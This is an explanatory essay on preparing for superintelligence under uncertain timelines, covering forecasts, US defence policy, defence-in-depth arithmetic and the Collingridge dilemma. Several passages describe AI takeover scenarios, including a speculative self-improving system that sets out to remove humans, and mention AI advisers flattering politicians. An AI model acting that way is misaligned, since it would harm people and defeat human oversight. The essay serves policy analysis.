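# Can societies prepare for superintelligence before they know when it will arrive?

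## What does it mean to prepare for superintelligence without knowing when it will come?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026, no publicly known system fits that description, but many researchers, company leaders and officials expect one, some of them within a few years. Preparing for it means doing work now, such as research, legislation, staffing and public education, that should help when it arrives, even though nobody knows when that will be. Some people think this work can succeed only if it starts early, while others think much of it will be wasted because the problems will turn out to be quite different from the ones people prepared for.

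### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, is a lower bar than superintelligence, but how much lower depends on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and human staff checked, lists eight definitions. The one in OpenAI's charter is systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A common survey definition is AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A stricter one is AI that equals the best professionals at virtually everything cognitive, which comes close to superintelligence. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about what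 machines could do or about the full automation of labour. In wargames held in 2024, players' policy advice varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they had in mind and the time they thought they had left.

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation, whatever its internal design. One test would be whether it doubles the rate of technological progress. Holden Karnofsky's original 2016 definition required a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet that standard while still being poor at many things, and a superintelligence that was never used outside the laboratory might not meet it.

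An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could push a century of technological progress into a few years. Much of that technology would be dual-use, meaning that people could use it for both peaceful purposes and serious harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help criminals break in.

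Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the US government now says "super intelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence", although some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. An American official who announces a "super intelligence" programme in late 2026 may therefore mean ordinary AI software.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models already work as agents that take a goal, then plan and carry out the steps themselves, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, the evaluation group METR estimated that one leading model could complete tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Its abilities are still uneven across kinds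 of tasks, and methods of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend) are still imperfect.

### From speculation to government planning

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the basic idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His paper opened by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, a line that later retellings often omit but Gizmodo includes.

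Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the argument towards danger in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that catastrophe was the likely default outcome and rejected the assumption that nobody needed to take the risk seriously yet. Uncertainty about timing was part of the worry from the start. The book's best-known image, which the New Yorker profile *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) picked out, is of humans as small children playing with a bomb and not knowing when it will go off.

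Eleven years after the book, the worry reached American law. In December 2025 the U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, told the Pentagon to set up a committee of its most senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee is to write policy for AI that approaches or achieves AGI, and its report is due on 31 January 2027. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) pointed out in *The NDAA*, and by 30 June 2026 no public document showed whether the committee existed. (The Pentagon had no duty to publish one.)

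On 29 September 2026 the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Five days later President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts, but he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

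### Date, form and recognition

Engineers in earthquake zones prepare fairly well for an event they cannot date, but they know what an earthquake is and that people will notice one. Societies preparing for superintelligence don't know when it will arrive, and they also don't know exactly what it will be and may not recognize it when it comes.

Some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, while the median answer in the large survey of researchers was 2047. Preparations have to last if they are to be useful across that range. An emergency fund that runs out in three years, or a team that disbands after its first report, would help only if AGI came early.

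It is also unclear what form the technology will take. Congress told the Pentagon committee to study today's leading models, "world models", software agents, neuromorphic computing (hardware patterned on the nervous system), ideas from cognitive science, new chip designs and any other technologies the committee saw fit to include. Congress was in effect admitting that nobody knows which route leads to AGI. This uncertainty matters because safety methods can be specific to a design. For example, a technique for inspecting the reasoning that a language model writes out in words would be of little use on a system that does not reason in words.

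*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) calls this situation an "unseen risk", meaning one that a fairly small group of people could set off without being aware of the possible harm. Such a risk would most plausibly come from an unprecedented technology, and advanced AI is among the paper's examples. The paper recommends general habits over tailored defences: sound risk management wherever people do plausibly dangerous work, regular scanning for new hazards, and channels for getting warnings to people who can act on them.

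Superintelligence could also arrive without people recognising it. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that forecasters often conflate: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when the company or its customers later use it in widely used products; and when it eventually affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. AI may move far faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

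The gap is a problem for anyone who plans to act "when AGI arrives". Some dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or biology, may come before AGI by any definition, and laboratory tests may not settle whether an AI has a broad capability. One remedy is to agree in advance on triggers, observable events that signal when to review a plan or act. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers let officials respond without first arguing about what counts as AGI. But someone has to measure whether these events have happened, and only the companies can measure the second one well.

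### What would have to mature

People who want preparation to begin early usually want to improve scientific understanding, institutions and public awareness, all of which currently lag.

Developers and governments judge AI systems largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates the scores. These faults weaken safety rules that depend on knowing what a model can do.

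The Pentagon again offers an example for institutions. In 2022 it assigned one office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 that office had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

The public can pay a lot of attention to AI and still be misled about it. In late January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents as members, became a sensation. Security researchers then revealed that its databases were exposed and that humans were directing much of the activity.

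People disagree about how broad the preparation should be. A common view among those who expect superintelligence is that everything depends on alignment, because humanity permanently loses control if it fails, and aligned AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view, pointing to the risk that a human group seizes power through its control of superintelligence, and to new weapons, the legal standing of digital beings and claims on resources in space. They argue that people cannot always leave such decisions to a future AI. If they are right, a world with excellent alignment science but no working institutions would still be unprepared.

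### Prevention, response and resilience

Preparations also differ in when they are meant to stop a disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes a catastrophe that has started less likely to become global. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in human extinction. The boundaries between the layers are not sharp, and the same activity may help at more than one.

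Their arithmetic is simple. Let c be the probability that a given risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction from that risk is

p = c × g × e.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.4. Then p is 4 percent. Halving any one of the three brings p down to 2 percent. But subtracting 0.1 from c brings p down to 2 percent, while subtracting 0.1 from g brings it down only to 3.2 percent. Planners should therefore ask which factor they can halve most cheaply, and how many times. The first gains at any layer tend to be the cheapest, so a large budget usually does best when it is spread over all three.

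The exception is a layer where failure is close to certain and hard to change. Once a large asteroid has struck, little can keep the damage local, so money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and to securing food supplies for afterwards. AI may be a similar case. In a scenario the paper describes as speculative, a system improves itself unexpectedly fast and sets out to remove humans as an obstacle. The harm could grow in a single leap, leaving few chances to respond, and a deliberate adversary can anticipate plans for survival. If g and e are both near 1, nearly all the useful work lies in prevention, which has to come first. This conclusion depends on the scenario, and response becomes worth much more if AI causes harm in smaller and slower steps.

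Responding to a disaster also takes preparation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise governments to detect damage early, keep teams and plans ready so they can act quickly once they detect it, and make sure the disaster cannot disable the plans. They give the example of a contingency plan for a power cut that is stored only on a computer, where the power cut could make it inaccessible.

### A yardstick for past cases

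Societies have prepared for other dangers, including nuclear weapons and pandemics. Learning from those cases requires asking, in each case, whether the preparation was in place before the danger arrived, whether anyone used it, and whether it improved the outcome.

The answer to the opening question depends on lead time and warning time. Lead time is how long a preparation takes to start working. Warning time is the time between clear evidence that a danger is close and the danger itself. If lead time is longer than warning time, the work has to begin before the evidence is clear. For example, a coastal town gets a few days' notice of a hurricane. It can wait for the forecast to evacuate, because that takes a day or two, but a sea wall takes years to build, so the town has to start before the hurricane is forecast.

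AI policy already has measurable lead times. The defence act that created the steering committee also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems are due in January 2028, just over two years after enactment. By comparison, four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. Preparations should count as "in place" only when they work, and an oversight office with seven of its 10 posts empty would hardly qualify.

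Officials can have a good plan and not use it, so whether they used a plan is a separate question from whether it was good. Records and witnesses can usually establish at least whether they used it.

The question about outcomes is the hardest, because it compares what happened with something that did not. History ran once. The preparedness paradox makes the comparison harder still: preparation that succeeds makes the danger look as if it had never been serious. The damage stays small, people see small damage, and they conclude that the effort was wasted. (The management writers Day and Dennis, in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, use nearly the same phrase for something else, the tendency of organisations to do nothing about a credible warning when its timing is uncertain.)

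It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit the preparation whenever no disaster follows. The preparation may have worked, but the danger may also have been slight, or people may have been lucky, and those who ran the programme have every reason to prefer the first explanation. The problem is worse when disasters are rare. If the programme in the illustration above really did cut the risk from 4 percent to 2, the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 98 percent with the programme and 96 percent without it. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence of whether the programme was worth having.

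Better evidence can come from comparing two countries or firms that faced the same danger with different levels of preparation. It can also come from a programme's record of the faults it caught, if engineers can work out what those faults would have done. Near misses help too, when investigators can identify what stopped them. Where a case offers none of these, nobody knows the answer to the third question.

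## How uncertain is the date, and would the arrival be recognised?

Forecasts made in 2026 for when AI will match or beat the best human experts range from 2027 to well past 2050. Different methods and definitions explain some of that spread. But Sarma and colleagues found that even people who share the same training, employer and data often give very different dates, so agreeing on a definition would not settle the date.

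### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest way to estimate the date is to ask the people who build AI. Surveys show what the field believes and how its beliefs change between rounds, but they can't show that the field is good at predicting AGI, because no forecast of AGI has yet come true. Older predictions have a poor record. One analysis of 95 predictions, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Survey medians also depend on the analyst's choices. In the largest series of surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analyst must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

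Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from many people and reward accuracy. They react to news faster than an annual survey does, and they have a strong record on short-term, well-specified questions. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. However, a platform has to define exactly what counts as AGI, and its definition is usually narrower and easier to meet than the full idea, which makes the forecast date earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* adds that a combined forecast can shift because different people are answering. Skill at short-term questions also may not carry over to long-term ones like AGI. In one tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of structured argument.

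Some forecasts of AGI are based on computing power. In the most influential one, from 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs, worked out how much computing power it might take to train a comparable AI, and projected when that much would be available. Her median date was around 2050. Analysts who put newer data into such models get dates around 2030. People using this method have to state their assumptions, so others can challenge them. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of ten or more, modest changes to them can shift the forecast by decades, and nobody has shown that matching the brain's computing power is enough for AGI.

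Trend extrapolation takes something measurable and extends the line. The usual choice is METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI completes half the time. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

The horizon was nearly five hours in December 2025, three doublings short of a 40-hour working week. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate it would reach 40 hours around September 2027. But *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now puts the doubling time at four months, which would bring the date forward to about December 2026.

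The formula doesn't show whether the trend will continue or what horizon would matter. Kokotajlo had assumed that an AI would have to manage three-year tasks with 80 percent reliability before a leading company would rather lay off its programmers than give up its AI. In April 2026 he cut that to one year because a new model had been impressive. Four months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

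The measurements are also getting less precise as the models improve. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that by early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but that METR had so few tests of that length that the 95 percent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

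Firms are spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, presumably because they expect something large, though a firm might spend that heavily only for fear of falling behind. The biggest spenders also make the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm those predictions. Sarma and colleagues rate the growth in computing power, the scale of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, but any specific year as a weak one.

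### How the wording moves the answer

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. It asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116.

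The two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers put it 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by noting that full automation needs economic deployment as well as ability. But the survey asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. It seems more likely that people imagine something different when asked about whole jobs than when asked about tasks.

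Both medians had also moved a long way in a year. The 2022 survey had put them at 2060 and 2164.

### Forecasts from 2026

The table below gives newer forecasts, as ranges where the forecasters supplied them. *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, includes his own distribution and Kokotajlo's from early 2026. The panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The November group forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo. The researcher Ege Erdil gave dates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. Patel had announced a change of mind two weeks earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

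| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% only after 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Much the same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
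| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

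Kokotajlo's early distribution shows why a single year misleads. It peaks in 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that the milestone would come by then. The median is 2030, but most people who heard that as "four years" would take it to mean three to five. Ord suggests that a sensible policymaker who heard the whole distribution would conclude that the milestone could be anywhere from next year to six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range.

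The median expert on the panel gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The table multiplies the panel's conditional figures by 0.8 to include the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The results are approximate because the medians come from separate questions. On these numbers, AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

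The panel also had to use a strict test for AGI. The AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces, and beat the professionals on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, and more than half the panel must agree that AGI exists. A company could therefore have such a system in its own laboratory for some time before AGI arrived by the panel's test.

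The newest group forecast is much earlier than the others. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of its authors, gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. By 10 November, all the authors thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

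The group's simple extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on one company's recent figures or on self-reports of how much AI speeds people up. METR gave only a rough estimate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. The authors published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions.

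According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that month that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though he gave no date for AGI. Erdil and Christiano both know the field well, but they disagree about whether the next three years are likely to be decisive.

### What past forecasts got wrong

It is already possible to score forecasts of the steps towards AGI, though not of AGI itself. Todd (2026) did this for the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A forecaster who expected what the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

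Todd forecast faster progress than most, but several of the forecasts were still far too low. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The largest error was about new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science.

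Todd blames two mistakes. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10 to 20 percent takes no longer than going from 2 to 4.

Forecasts for a single year look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were fairly close on most of the other benchmarks. Their one clear miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

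The dates given by the panel in the table should probably be earlier. The panel answered before AI solved the Millennium problem, and its experts' median forecast for one of METR's measures at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Forecasters who have already adopted the faster trend, as Todd reports doing by the end of 2025, don't need the same correction. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

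Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later revised that figure to about 75 percent. Both moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Forecasters can easily overcorrect when they adjust for the latest surprise.

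People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Nicholas Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for 90 percent confidence ranges on AI progress. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. If AGI forecasters do the same, the spreads in the table should be wider at both ends.

### Will the uncertainty clear in time?

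Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no generally recognised sign that such AI is about to arrive. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in 10 did so when two actors sat in the room and ignored it. In Yudkowsky's view, the main use of a fire alarm is that everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Without an alarm, people often have evidence of a fire but don't feel free to act on it.

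Yudkowsky argued that no event will serve as an unmistakable sign that AGI is near. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can think it is far away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, and they flew two years later. Experts also disagree about what the last few years before AGI would look like, so any particular achievement can seem like either a sign of it or just another clever program. If Yudkowsky is right, people who wait for an unmistakable sign will act too late.

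The past few years fit this fairly well. AI systems passed professional examinations, exhausted benchmarks that their designers had expected to last for years, and spread among consumers very quickly. Sarma and colleagues observe that policy did not change dramatically in response to any single one of these. They offer some reasons: it is hard to specify a threshold in advance, people dispute its importance when it comes, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. (Their review came out before the White House order on "super intelligence" in September 2026.)

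People already disagree about whether AGI is here. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the leading systems of the time should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar a little higher but accepts that the matter is debatable. Sarma and colleagues describe one attempt to measure AGI, which compares AI with a well-educated adult across 10 areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. Such unevenness makes progress hard to judge, because an AI that beats people in 80 percent of areas might be nearly finished, or the last 20 percent might be the hardest part.

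Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can see the cloud from below and plan for it, but once inside they can't say when they entered it. Later they all agree that they are above it. If Ord is right, people will argue about AGI while they pass through it, and will agree about superintelligence only once they have it. Ord therefore expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way, when only rushed and blunt responses will be left, and advises planning for the whole range of dates.

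Others think there will be plenty of warning. Christiano argued in 2018 that AI will speed up AI research slightly before it speeds it up a lot, and that weaker systems will transform the world before stronger ones exist. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which would be hard to overlook. Some with a related view think that limited hardware or data, or diminishing returns, will slow progress even after AI can do all the research, so a decade or more might pass before superintelligence.

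Good evidence supports part of this. AI's abilities have grown through many visible steps, and people who follow the subject have changed their minds because of them. Patel did so largely because of AI's advances in mathematics. Erdil's median date for automating all remote work used to be 2045, a little later than the new date for full automation. But AI has solved a Millennium problem without yet having any large effect on GDP, so a government that waited for growth of 19 percent might wait until long after the abilities it was worried about had appeared.

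Outsiders may also miss the steps if AI speeds up research inside a company before the company releases the results. Progress could then be gradual for its staff but sudden for everyone else. Many forecasts changed in November 2026 because of an estimate of one company's internal pace, which the public could not have measured. Gradual progress may also be quick. Christiano, who made the best-known case that progress would be gradual, now sees a high risk of takeover within three years.

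Better forecasting may help a little. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how quickly that skill fades on unusual ones. When AGI will arrive is an extremely unusual question, and forecasters have no past cases to learn from.

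## Must preparation begin early, or can it wait?

If nobody can determine when superintelligence will arrive until events are under way, people have to choose now which work to start and which to leave for later. MacAskill and Moorhouse would start much of it now. They agree that people can leave some problems for an aligned superintelligence to solve. But they would not leave problems that will arise, or that people will lose the chance to solve, before one is available.

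### Problems that arrive before the help

Some dangers require only moderately capable AI. AI that produces persuasive propaganda could damage public debate before anyone has AI good enough to help govern it. A small group inside a government or an AI company could also use moderately capable AI to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that danger to come before AI taking over on its own, because a takeover is easier when the AI has willing human partners who already hold some power. Nobody could then use a superintelligence to restore the balance, since the people who had seized power would control it.

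Leaders would also have to make decisions quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a quite different and much riskier decision.

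How much this matters depends on how fast progress becomes. Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speedup, but only in AI research. A speedup of that size would strain governments but leave them most of their usual time to think.

### Work that takes years

Some opportunities close early because people are setting precedents now. Governments are working out norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect whether countries later build armies of drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the next could still be in force when AI makes it practical to mine asteroids or send probes to other stars. (An agreement that lasts 60 years also preserves its mistakes for 60 years, which is a reason for care as well as for speed.)

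Other preparations take a long time, and intelligence alone may not speed them up. Treaties take years because governments have to agree with one another. Officials need time to learn a subject before they can judge advice about it. Voters and company boards choose leaders for years at a time, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office well before anyone expected it.

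MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Covid pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The delay happened even though everybody involved knew the emergency was real and the agency was trying to hurry.

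AI researchers could lose influence too. They can currently refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed lines, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest they form a union so that they can refuse together. But most of that influence will disappear once AI can do their jobs. Anyone who wants to organise such a union should therefore probably do it soon.

Some early work would make later help from AI more useful. Procurement and data rules often keep civil servants in sensitive posts from using the best AI models. If governments change those rules and train their staff now, officials could consult better AI as soon as it exists. Developers can also decide now whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician or challenge one, and whether it should help with a legal but dangerous grab for power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that getting good advice even a few months sooner could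 be enormously valuable during an intelligence explosion.

### A bargain that rivals can make only beforehand

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China both hope to reach superintelligence first, and that the winner could control everything. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. They could therefore agree in advance that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits.

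A simple formula shows why both could gain. Suppose that a share s of everything is worth √s to each side, so that each extra slice is worth less than the one before. A side with probability p of winning, and nothing if it loses, expects a value of

p × √1 + (1 − p) × √0 = p.

Each side should therefore prefer a guaranteed share s to the race if √s is greater than p, its chance of winning, or equivalently if s is greater than p². A side with a 20 percent chance of winning values a guaranteed 20 percent share at about 0.45, more than twice the 0.2 at which it values the race, and would settle for anything above 4 percent. Its rival, with an 80 percent chance, would settle for anything above 64 percent. Both sides are therefore better off than in the race under any split that gives the weaker side between 4 and 36 percent.

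The winner of the race has everything, which it values at 1. Handing over a promised 20 percent would reduce that value to about 0.89, so the winner has no selfish reason to keep the promise. The opportunity to agree on sharing also shrinks before the race ends. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 95 percent, it will refuse any share below about 90 percent, leaving its rival about 10 percent at most.

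Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If both sides believe they have an 80 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 64 percent, for a total of at least 128 percent. A deal also offers no gain to a government that values power in strict proportion to its amount, because that government would be indifferent between the guaranteed 20 percent and the gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the enormous wealth at stake makes sharing attractive, but admit that it would be very hard to make promises to share credible.

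The same logic applies within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose any limits. Such an agreement requires only that the parties be unsure who will benefit, so they can reach it without knowing when superintelligence will arrive or how it will work.

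### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse would postpone most work on nanotechnology and on technology that shapes human preferences. They expect both to come late in the period of rapid progress, when AI will be able to do far more of the work. They argue similarly that if AI will soon find drugs much faster, a chemist who searches for them by hand today helps mainly until that AI arrives. They would still like a few people to become experts in the postponed fields, because developments there could affect more urgent problems.

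Governments could also agree to postpone a problem. For example, they could promise not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for a while, so that people could consult a superintelligence about how to govern space before anyone claimed it.

These arguments show that people can't leave everything to a later AI, but they don't show that people today know what to do instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that somebody in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would have missed many of its main challenges. The case for waiting starts from the difficulty of foreseeing such challenges.

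### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know the harm, Collingridge argued, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

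The car was one of Collingridge's historical cases. *Annotations* (1904), an item in a medical journal, mentions the noise, the smell and the risk of sudden death, but focuses mainly on the dust that cars threw up from dry roads. Rules based on that complaint would have dealt with dust. *Locked into the car* (2018), by the Australian Council of Learned Academies, describes how mass adoption over the following decades brought congestion, accidents and sedentary habits. This growth in car use also brought roads, car parks and repair businesses, which made it hard for societies to choose differently.

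Collingridge also explained how planners can make themselves dependent on a technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), recount his example of energy planners who fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to plentiful energy and use more of it, so the forecast comes true. The planners conclude that they were right to build, and smaller or more efficient systems never get a proper trial.

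Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, to keep several technical options open, and to avoid large commitments that they can't make in small steps. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) similarly suggests keeping regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence, and studying the futures a technology might produce before it spreads.

Societies have often managed better than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about 40 years of experience and finds that regulators usually caught up with pollution, even after letting millions of dirty cars onto the road. They could because a pollutant's chemistry is familiar even when the machine emitting it is new. Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of the dilemma, has also proved safer than people feared. Nobody could calculate its risks exactly,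 but they were controllable because there were fairly few plants, and these had trained operators and several layers of backup equipment.

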